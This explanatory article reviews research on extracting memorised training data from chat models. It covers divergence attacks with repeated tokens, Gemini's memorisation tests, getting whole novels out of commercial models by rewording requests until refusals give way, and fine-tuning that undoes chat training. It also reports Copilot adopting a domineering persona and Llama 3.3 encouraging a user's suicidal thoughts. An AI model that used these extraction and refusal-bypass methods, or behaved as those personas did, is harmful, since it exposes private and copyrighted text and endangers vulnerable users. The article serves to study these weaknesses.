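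Filtering may be good enough for an ordinary chatbot trained on public web pages. OpenAI extended its filter within five days of Dropbox's report, and the leaks in that report were a software manual and part of the Bible. The case for filtering is much weaker for open models, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filters. It is also weaker for a model trained on medical records, because a later update can't undo the leak of a patient's file.

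## How often later models diverge and leak

Researchers at Google tested three generations of the company's Gemini models with repeated tokens. Every generation diverged often, but very little of what the models then wrote was training data. Other researchers, however, got one of these models to recite most of a novel.

### Google's divergence test

For *Gemini 2.5*, testers chose 125 characters that each form a single token and prompted the model 30 times per character, for a total of 3,750 prompts. The Gemini 2.5 models diverged about 59% of the time, and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite diverged about 69% of the time. After divergence, the rate of memorised text was about 0.2%.

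It is unclear what the 0.2% is a share of. According to the description of the method, the testers counted diverged outputs that match training data, but the result is a rate of "text emitted", which could mean tokens.

Of the 3,750 prompts, 59%, or about 2,200, produced diverged outputs. If the 0.2% leak rate counts outputs, only about four of those leaked. With so few leaks, the result depends heavily on chance, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%.

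If the rate counts tokens, the number of leaks depends on the length of the outputs, which Google doesn't give. If diverged outputs averaged 1,000 tokens, the testers would have had 2.2 million tokens, about 4,400 of them memorised. Those could be 88 passages of 50 tokens each, or a few long ones.

Tokens seem the more likely unit. Google's testers say they followed the test in the company's Gemini 1.5 report. Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe what is probably the same test, with 3,750 outputs from Gemini 1.5 Pro. They give the leak rate as a share of tokens.

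| Model | Divergence rate | Memorised share after divergence | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 0.35% | Tokens |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | about 69% | about 0.2% | Unclear |
| Gemini 2.5 | about 59% | about 0.2% | Unclear |

Google gives a single leak rate for the two newer generations, so the table can't show whether they differ.

The newer models diverged at least as often as Gemini 1.5 Pro. They may have diverged more because they refused less, since a model that refuses to repeat a character can't diverge. Google doesn't publish the refusal rates needed to check this. The comparison also mixes small and large models.

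The lower leak rate is weak evidence of progress too. Even if all the figures are shares of tokens, the newer models' higher divergence rate partly offsets it. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.12% for Gemini 2.5. If their diverged outputs were about equally long, an attacker would get roughly a quarter less memorised text per prompt from Gemini 2.5. But its leak rate, reported as "roughly 0.2%", could be a rounded 0.24%, which would almost eliminate the difference.

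Nasr and colleagues spent $113 attacking Gemini 1.5 Pro and obtained text from 23 training documents, or about $5 per document. The attack on ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) had produced memorised strings for less than a cent each.

Google tested Gemini with only single characters, which could have made the model look safer than it is. In the attack on ChatGPT, the most productive words yielded over a hundred times as much training data as the least productive. If some word has a similar effect on Gemini, Google's test would have missed it.

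### Why frequent divergence can produce few leaks

A model diverges when it stops repeating and writes something else. It leaks only if it then reproduces at least 50 consecutive tokens of a memorised passage, and most of what it could write at that point is not memorised.

Open models also diverge often but rarely leak. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, two Pythia models diverged into memorised text in under 0.05% of cases, and LLaMA 65B did so in under 0.14%. When Ko and colleagues prompted Llama 2 70B with repeated tokens, it also diverged far more often than it leaked.

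Base models also produce little memorized text when they write freely. When Nasr and colleagues prompted nine open base models with short snippets of Wikipedia, the share of output tokens in verbatim matches ranged from 0.094% for OPT 6.7B to 1.438% for RedPajama 7B. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 0.35% after divergence is within that range, so Gemini may simply write like a base model once it has diverged. If so, ChatGPT's 3% is the unusual result, at about twice the highest rate among the nine.

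This comparison is limited because the base models were given a snippet of ordinary prose to continue, while Gemini was given a long row of identical characters. Nobody has published how Gemini's own base model responds to either prompt. Gemini's alignment training might also still influence the text it writes after diverging. For example, a model that stops repeating a character and starts chatting about it has diverged, but that chat is unlikely to match a web page.

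The leak rate may also be low because Gemini has memorised less than ChatGPT had. Google has some evidence for this from a different test.

### Google's tests of discoverable memorisation

For *Gemini 2.5*, testers sampled more than 700,000 documents from the training data. They gave the model 50 tokens from each document and compared the next 50 tokens it produced with the original. An output counted as exactly memorised if every token matched, and as approximately memorised if it differed by no more than 10%. By this measure, the Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models memorised much less than Google's earlier large models. Google had adopted new methods for filtering and deduplicating its training data, which may have contributed.

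The testers ran the memorised outputs through software that detects personal information, and it flagged none from the newer models. This is fairly reassuring, because the software tends to flag too much. But when a model outputs very little memorised text in a random sample, the software has little to check. A sample of 700,000 could easily miss a few leaked phone numbers among billions of documents.

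*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes similar results for a family of Google's open models, which memorised long passages at a much lower rate than earlier models. The software again found no personal information in the memorised outputs. The versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters barely differed in how much they memorised, although larger models usually memorise more. Only the version with 1 billion parameters memorised noticeably less.

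These rates don't belong in the table above, because a model given the true beginning of a document has not diverged. Near-copies have become a larger share of what Google's models memorise. Counting them as memorised multiplied the amount of memorised text by about 1.5 for the first Gemma models and about 14 for Gemini 1.5. Google doesn't specify whether the 0.2% from the divergence test includes near-copies. If it counts only exact matches, the testers may have missed most of the training data in the diverged outputs.

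Google's later documentation has less on the subject. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports no tests of divergence or memorisation, and lists jailbreaks and possible degradation in long conversations as the model's main risks. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the earlier card for its approach to evaluating safety.

Google may still have run such a test, since the Gemini 3 Pro card describes its list of evaluations as incomplete. A published result would be useful because the card says the training data includes data from users of Google's products, which Google says it uses in line with its privacy policy and users' settings. Leaking this data could still do more harm than leaking web boilerplate, and outsiders would have no public copy to compare it with.

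### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other commercial models in August and September 2025, without using repetition. If a model's first reply was close enough to the original book, they kept asking for more. They supplied no more of the book than its opening sentence or two, so any other matching text had to come from the model.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, the researchers made random changes to the wording of the request until one version got through. If each version has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of N versions succeeds is

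1 − (1 − p)^N

Claude took 258 attempts before it continued the first Harry Potter book, and GPT-4.1 took 5,179. If each version of a prompt has a 0.1% chance of success (p), someone who tries 258 versions has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tries 5,179 has a chance of more than 99%.

The researchers needed a stricter test for copying than the usual 50 tokens, which is about 38 words. A long reply about a famous novel will contain many short phrases from it even if the model is making up the rest. They therefore looked for runs of identical words, joined runs separated by only a few changed words, and discarded any passage with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is

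share recovered = matching words in the remaining passages / words in the book

If the model writes 70 words of the book correctly, gets three wrong, and writes the next 50 correctly, the two correct runs together count as 120 words. A run of 90 correct words with no suitable run nearby to combine with counts as zero. Text in the wrong order may not count either, so the score can underestimate how much the model reproduced.

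Each row of the table gives the results of one run for the first Harry Potter book. The cost excludes the search for a successful first request.

| Model | Share recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

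The longest string from the 2023 attack on ChatGPT had just over 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words. The longest passage from Gemini was more than ten times that length, though it may include small errors, whereas the ChatGPT string was exact.

Claude also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, and at least 32% of three other books. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was still about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 scored zero on the same book. It wrote a version of the opening scene with the same characters and similar events, but in different words, so it correctly didn't count toward the score.

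The researchers tried thirteen books, mostly ones that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much of an average book these models could recite. None of the four models correctly continued the opening of *The Duchess War*, a less famous novel. As a control, the researchers also used a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and all four failed on that too. The method is therefore unlikely to produce matches by chance.

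The models were run with different settings, so the table is not a ranking of them. The researchers mostly reported the run that recovered the most text, and small changes to the settings greatly changed how much of the Harry Potter book Gemini produced.

### How both results can be true of Gemini 2.5

Gemini 2.5 Pro had memorised most of a novel, despite its low leak rate in Google's divergence test. The test's prompt, a row of repeated characters, was not particularly likely to make the model output the novel.

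Google's sample of 700,000 documents is also consistent with this. Copies of a very popular book can appear in many places in a training set, which makes the book much easier to memorise than a typical web page. A model could have memorised a hundred famous novels and still score close to zero on a random sample of its training data, because those novels would make up so little of the sample.

OpenAI's GPT-4 is an earlier case of the same kind. After the repeated-word attack failed on it, Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned it to continue text, using 1,000 memorised strings from ChatGPT. They then prompted it with short snippets of Wikipedia. Memorised text that was not in the fine-tuning data made up 11.35% of the tokens it wrote, up from 0.60% before fine-tuning. GPT-4 can't have learned all that text from a thousand short strings, so it must have memorised it beforehand.

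A low leak rate under repetition is still useful information, because the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT was a privacy problem in that the attacker didn't need to know anything beforehand. On Google's figures, the same kind of prompt gets very little from Gemini. To get a novel out of Gemini, the researchers had to know which novel they wanted and how it began. An attacker who wants a stranger's email signature usually doesn't know who the person is or what page the signature is on.

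But the rate measures only what one kind of prompt can extract. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* calls extraction an imperfect measuring tool. Success is evidence that a model has memorised a text, but failure may mean only that the researchers used the wrong method. GPT-4.1's 4.0%, for example, doesn't show whether it had memorised the second chapter, because it refused to continue after the first. Ahmed and colleagues later started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried when the model refused. GPT-4.1 sometimes granted a request it had earlier refused, and different starting points could bring out different memorised passages.

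## What divergence shows about safety training

GPT-4.1 sometimes granted requests for text from a novel after refusing the same requests earlier, so its refusals didn't show that the text had been removed from the model. Similarly, alignment training in general might remove unwanted behaviour or only make it less likely in ordinary use.

### The prefix-completion test

The most direct evidence comes from a 2023 test by Nasr and colleagues, who took the 1,000 longest strings that ChatGPT had printed during the repeated-word attack. They gave each string back to ChatGPT without its last 50 tokens, and it supplied the missing part exactly in 3.5% of cases. Given the same beginnings, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the related model without chat training, completed 75% of them, or 84% with small errors allowed.

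ChatGPT had therefore memorised at least 965 passages that it did not complete when someone typed their beginnings. OpenAI probably fine-tuned ChatGPT and the instruct model on different data, so the passages that both had memorised most likely came from their shared pre-training. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning is too short to erase much of this text, since earlier studies found that models can take several passes over new data to forget what they have memorised.

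The gap between 3.5% and 75% doesn't isolate the effect of alignment training. ChatGPT received each beginning inside a chat template, and Nasr and colleagues don't report how many of its failures were refusals, conversational replies or wrong continuations. But training must account for some of the gap, because Llama 2-Chat 70B leaked much less than its base model even when both received the prompts as raw text.

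The result is a warning about audits that use only natural prompts. Suppose that such an audit detects a share s of the passages a model has memorised. The true share is then roughly

share memorised ≈ share completed / s

If an auditor tried 10,000 training passages and ChatGPT completed 5, the completion rate would be 0.05%. Dividing by s, the share of memorised passages that ChatGPT completes (0.035), gives an estimate that it memorised about 1.4% of the 10,000. This estimate is rough, because s was measured on strings that appeared during a divergence attack, and these may be easier or harder to complete than other memorised text. An auditor who has only natural prompts can't estimate s.

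Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers test for discoverable memorisation. For a chatbot, this makes sense only if they test the base model, since the same test on ChatGPT missed nearly everything. The instruct model's 75% suggests that auditing the base model would have been fairly easy, but OpenAI had not released that model, so outsiders could not audit it.

### Recovering the text by fine-tuning

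For the 2025 version of the study, Nasr and colleagues tried to reverse the chat training. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to continue text instead of replying to it. They made two versions of each model, one trained on 1,000 documents from The Pile and one on 1,000 strings from the repeated-word attack. The fine-tuning cost $3 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $30 for GPT-4. They also fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 70B in both ways.

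They then prompted each model with short snippets of Wikipedia and searched the output for verbatim matches that were not in the fine-tuning data. The table shows the share of output tokens in such matches. The last column gives the rate for a related model without chat training.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After The Pile | After extracted strings | Related model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% | 2.48% (gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct) |
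| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.8% | 11.35% | none tested |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% | 4.11% (Llama 2 70B) |

The share of gpt-3.5-turbo's outputs that contained a match rose from 0.29% before fine-tuning to as much as 23.73% afterwards. The first figure is only about three outputs out of 1,000, so the reported 210-fold increase in memorised tokens is imprecise, but the rise is far too large to be chance.

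A second test also suggests that the models had stored this text before the fine-tuning. The researchers had kept some of the extracted strings out of the fine-tuning data. Given the beginnings of these strings, fine-tuned versions of gpt-3.5-turbo reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in over 75% of cases. In the 2023 test, the instruct model's rate was about the same, while ChatGPT's was 3.5%. The two tests cut the strings at different points, but this can hardly explain the gap between 3.5% and 75%. The chat training must have suppressed the passages rather than erased them, because three dollars' worth of fine-tuning on other text could not have restored erased passages.

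The highest rates in the table overstate how much memorised text the chat training was suppressing. After fine-tuning on extracted strings, gpt-3.5-turbo emitted nearly seven times as much memorised text as the instruct model. If fine-tuning had only returned it to continuing text, its rate should have been closer to the instruct model's. The excess probably comes from the fine-tuning examples, which were all memorised passages and so trained the model to recite. The 4.27% rate after fine-tuning on The Pile is a better estimate of what the chat training suppressed.

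Llama 2-Chat fits the suppression account less well. Its base model is public, so the two can be compared directly, and fine-tuning restored at most about a third of the base model's rate. The chat training may have erased some of the text, or the fine-tuning may have been too weak to recover it all. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the model holds more memorised data that is difficult to extract. The extracted strings also came from ChatGPT, so they may have suited Llama less well. When Ko and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on mismatched questions and answers, they also recovered only part of what the base model leaked.

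Fine-tuning gives an attacker more control than a repeated word does, because the fine-tuned model will continue text the attacker chooses. The researchers gave it snippets of copyrighted books and highly toxic passages, and it reproduced at least 50 tokens for 4% of the samples in each set. They don't know how many of the samples were in OpenAI's training data, so the model may have reproduced a larger share of those that were. A fine-tuned GPT-4 also reconstructed parts of several *New York Times* articles.

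Personal details were much rarer in outputs from the fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo than in diverged outputs. Only three of the fine-tuned model's outputs contained a phone number or email address, compared with 9.5% of the diverged outputs. The kind of text an attack recovers therefore depends on the method, and no single attack gives a representative sample of what a model has memorised.

### Unsafe text and failed refusals

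Alignment training is also meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers, so divergence might make a model unsafe. Some diverged text is unpleasant. When Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat explicit words, it sometimes printed explicit text, and other outputs included dating websites and material about guns and war. For the 2025 paper, they used an automatic tool designed to detect toxic language in online discussions, and it gave 133 diverged outputs a toxicity score above 50%. If the tool checked the same 15,309 outputs as the search for phone numbers and email addresses, that is just under 0.9% of them.

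In Dropbox's tests in October 2023, Breitenbach and Wood put thousands of copies of an ordinary word before a harmless question, and GPT-3.5 replied with invented text about dogs' health that used explicit anatomical terms. They don't report how often this happened. These terms may have been out of place, but they aren't necessarily harmful in a text about animal health.

No model complied with a harmful request in these cases. The users had asked the models to repeat a word or answer an innocent question. To measure harmful compliance, researchers would have to request something that the developer trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon, and count how often the model provided it. No published study of divergence attacks seems to have done this.

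Researchers could test whether divergence weakens a model's refusals by making the model diverge and then sending a harmful request in the same conversation. As a control, they would send the same request after an equally long stretch of ordinary text. If the model complied more often after diverging, divergence would have weakened its refusals. Without the control, the length of the conversation could explain the result.

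If divergence made a chat model behave like a base model, it might stop refusing harmful requests. Base models will explain how to make illegal drugs if prompted to, according to Understanding AI's article *The many masks LLMs wear*. However, a model that is reciting a cookie notice isn't answering a request, and its chat behaviour may return when the user sends another message. Dropbox found that repetition could make a model ignore a developer's instructions, but this doesn't show that divergence removes refusals, because those instructions were part of the prompt, whereas training builds refusals into the model's weights.

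Leaked data and failed refusals are different findings. A model could refuse every harmful request and still print a stranger's phone number, while another might help someone build a weapon despite having memorised no private text.

### Training that acts on the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that alignment training is easy to get around because it mostly changes how a reply begins. They compared aligned models with their base models on harmful requests and found that the predictions differed most over the first few tokens of the reply. They also showed that a base model becomes much more likely to refuse if someone writes the opening words of a refusal for it, since even an ordinary next-token predictor will usually follow an apology with a refusal.

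A safeguard that depends on a reply's first tokens fails when something gets the model past them. Qi and colleagues taught models to recover later in a reply by training them on examples that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal.

A small change to the probabilities at the start of a reply would fit the prefix-completion test well. If ChatGPT's first token belongs to a greeting or an apology, the rest of the reply can't be the missing end of a web page, so this change would be enough to hide a passage that the model could otherwise complete. It would also be easy to reverse, which fits the low cost of the fine-tuning.

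Shallow alignment training might also help explain leaks after repetition. ChatGPT typically diverged after writing "poem" several hundred times, far beyond the opening of its reply. If alignment training had barely changed its predictions that far into a reply, the text that followed would resemble a base model's. But shallow training can't be why the model stops repeating the word, because base models diverge too. The attention-sink account is an attempt to explain why the repetition stops.

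Qi and colleagues studied refusals of harmful requests, so their measurements don't show that training suppresses memorised text in the same way. Researchers could check this by comparing an open chat model's predictions with its base model's at each position in a memorised passage. If the two differed only over the first few tokens, shallow training would explain the suppression.

### The assistant as one role among many

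Another explanation concerns the character a chat model plays. A base model learns from text by many kinds of writers and has no personality of its own. Understanding AI gives the example of a base model that answers "What's the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, as if continuing a quiz. Alignment training teaches the model to write as a helpful assistant almost all the time, but it may still be able to write in other roles.

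In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this assistant role in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. It answered 240 questions in each role under each of five instructions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. Another model judged whether each reply was in character. The researchers averaged the activations over the replies that were in character to get a vector for each role, and did the same for replies in which the model behaved normally.

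They then looked for the direction along which the role vectors varied most. It was very similar in all three models, with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The normal assistant was almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis separately, as a difference between averages:

a = (average activations as the assistant) − (average activations in other roles)

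The projection of a reply's activations h onto this axis, (h · a) / ‖a‖, measures how close the model is to its usual role.

When the researchers pushed a model's activations slightly away from the assistant end of the axis, the model became more willing to adopt another identity. A stronger push often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Conversations about coding and other practical tasks kept the models close to their usual role, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within a normal range on the axis reduced this behaviour. Lu and colleagues conclude that alignment training moves models into the assistant's region but "only loosely tethers them to it".

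The roles seem to exist before alignment training, because the researchers found nearly the same directions of variation in the base version of Gemma. But the base model was processing replies that the aligned version had written, so the result shows only that it represents the roles similarly, not that it would play them the same way.

If this account applies to divergence, a long run of one word moves the model out of its assistant role, and the model then writes in some other style from its training data. Lu and colleagues did not test repeated words. Someone could do so by measuring a model's position on the axis throughout a repeated-word reply, to see whether the position falls before the model stops repeating the word. If it fell only afterwards, losing the role would be a result of divergence, not its cause.

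Persona changes and divergence also produce different kinds of output. In 2024, according to Understanding AI, one prompt led Microsoft's Copilot to call itself SupremacyAGI and demand that users kneel. Copilot's character had changed, but it was still replying to the user. A diverged model may print a bitcoin address or a page of JavaScript, neither of which has an obvious speaker. Even in normal conversations, the role directions explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activations. A model's role is therefore only one part of its internal state, and repetition may disturb other parts too.

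### A formula for when a conversation tips

A third line of work concerns predicting when a language model's output will turn from desirable to undesirable. In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) derive a formula for this from a simplified model of attention. They argue that alignment training can delay the change or prevent it in particular cases but can't remove the mechanism behind it.

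They represent desirable content by a vector B and undesirable content by a vector D. Each is the average of a model's activations for six example phrases, such as "The Earth is round" for B and "The Earth is flat" for D. The items in the conversation so far have vectors P₁, P₂ and so on. In their model, attention pulls the conversation towards the content with which it overlaps most, and the output tips after n* desirable items:

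n* = [Σ (Pᵢ · B − Pᵢ · D) × exp(Pᵢ · B / T)] / [(B · D − B · B) × exp(B · B / T)]

The sum covers every earlier item, T is a constant that depends on the model, and n* is rounded up to a whole number.

Suppose the conversation is one question, with P · B = 0.5, P · D = 0.2, B · B = 0.6, B · D = 0.7 and T = 1. The numerator is 0.3 × e^0.5 and the denominator is 0.1 × e^0.6, which gives about 2.7, so the model should give three desirable items and then an undesirable one. If P · D were 0.6 instead, the numerator would be negative, and the output should be undesirable from the start. If B · B were larger than B · D, desirable output would reinforce itself and the model would not tip.

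Delayed tipping therefore requires B · D to be greater than B · B. This is possible only if D is longer than B, because the dot product of two vectors of equal length can't exceed the dot product of either one with itself. So the prediction depends partly on the lengths of the two averages, which have no obvious connection with safety.

The formula also doesn't directly represent the order of a conversation, since a sum is the same in any order. Yet order is central to the researchers' examples. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* describes how GPT-2 gave acceptable answers to a series of questions when "Are vaccines bad?" came first and worrying ones when it came last. The model's replies could explain the difference, because they become part of the conversation and vary with the order of the questions. The researchers also have a fuller equation that tracks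 order, but they tested the simplified formula.

### How well the formula predicts

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on three questions in six open models with 124 to 410 million parameters. They report that it was right in 16 of the 18 cases. But the output was undesirable immediately in 13 cases, so always predicting that would have been right 13 times. A method with that success rate would get 16 or more right by luck about 9% of the time, even if all 18 cases were independent. They aren't, since each question appears six times and some of the models are closely related. The result is therefore weak evidence that the formula predicts much better than that simple guess.

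A follow-up, Johnson and Huo's *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), adds the much larger Pythia 12B and reports 19 correct predictions out of 21. It compares this with a 50% success rate, though the simple guess would have been a more demanding comparison. Johnson and Huo also ran a version of the calculation 50 times through one transformer layer with random weights, and the output always tipped within 12 steps. This shows that common transformer components don't cancel the effect in their simplified setting, but it provides little information about trained models, whose weights aren't random.

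The same paper cites evidence from commercial chatbots, including 207,443 chatbot replies from conversations with 19 people whom the chatbots had harmed. Undesirable content earlier in a conversation was the strongest predictor of more of it later, while the conversation's length made almost no difference. This fits the formula, but it would also fit any theory in which models imitate what is already in the conversation. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* notes that the researchers couldn't test the formula on ChatGPT or Claude because outsiders can't see the inner workings of those models.

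The journal *Patterns* published the work on 8 October 2026. Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield who was not involved, told Live Science that the simplified model cannot represent safety training and that the researchers tested only old, basic models. Johnson replied that these models have the same basic design as current ones and that some were fairly large. Xing's first criticism is slightly too strong, since the formula could represent alignment training as a change in B and D. But the researchers did not measure such a change, and the models in their timing test (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT) had no safety training. To support their claim about alignment, they could calculate n* for an open base model and its chat version and check both predictions against the models' replies.

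The formula would also be hard to apply to divergence attacks. It needs examples of the undesirable content in advance, and Nautilus reports that it works best when the choice is between one good answer and one bad one. After hundreds of copies of "poem", the next text could be a poem, a software licence or nonsense, so there is no single D to measure.

### Does divergence reveal a model's true nature?

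The repeated-word attack makes ChatGPT, which is normally polite, produce very different text. Some people take this as showing what a chatbot is really like underneath its training.

The output itself gives little support to this idea. Much of it is meaningless, and the small memorised part consists of other people's writing. A model that recites "The Raven" or an investment firm's legal disclaimer isn't expressing a mood or opinion of its own. These passages show which texts appeared in the training data often enough for the model to memorise them, but not what the model would do if it had a choice.

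Divergence doesn't necessarily reveal a hidden goal. If long repetition causes the model to process later copies of a word as the first word of a new document, it will predict whatever usually follows such a beginning. The output then reflects the model's training data and the way the computation went wrong.

Published results suggest that there is no one true character behind the assistant. If there were, different ways of disturbing a model should tend to bring it out, but they produce different behavior. Repetition produces web text and nonsense, an artificial push along the assistant axis can produce mystical speeches, and an emotional conversation can produce a companion who agrees with everything. These experiments used different models, so the comparison is loose, but none of them found a stable character with aims of its own. The base model wouldn't reveal one either, because it writes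 in whatever voice suits the text it is given.

The ordinary behaviour of gpt-3.5-turbo gave a misleading picture of how much text it had memorised. Ordinary behaviour could also hide a dangerous skill, such as finding security flaws in software, that a developer has trained a model not to use. Evidence about memorised text doesn't prove this, since a skill is not stored as a fixed string of words, but it is a good reason not to assume that training has removed the skill.

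It would be stronger evidence of a hidden goal if a model consistently acted towards one end in several situations and after several kinds of disturbance, and the training data offered no simpler explanation. Divergence studies measure copied text and aren't designed to find this pattern. The output they examine, such as a list of countries, also gives a model little opportunity to pursue a plan.

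These experiments can test whether a particular piece of text or knowledge survived training. A developer has better ways to test this than prompting with a repeated word, because it can examine its own base model or fine-tune a copy of the finished model and see what reappears. Nasr and colleagues spent three dollars on the fine-tuning when they ran the second kind of check on gpt-3.5-turbo.
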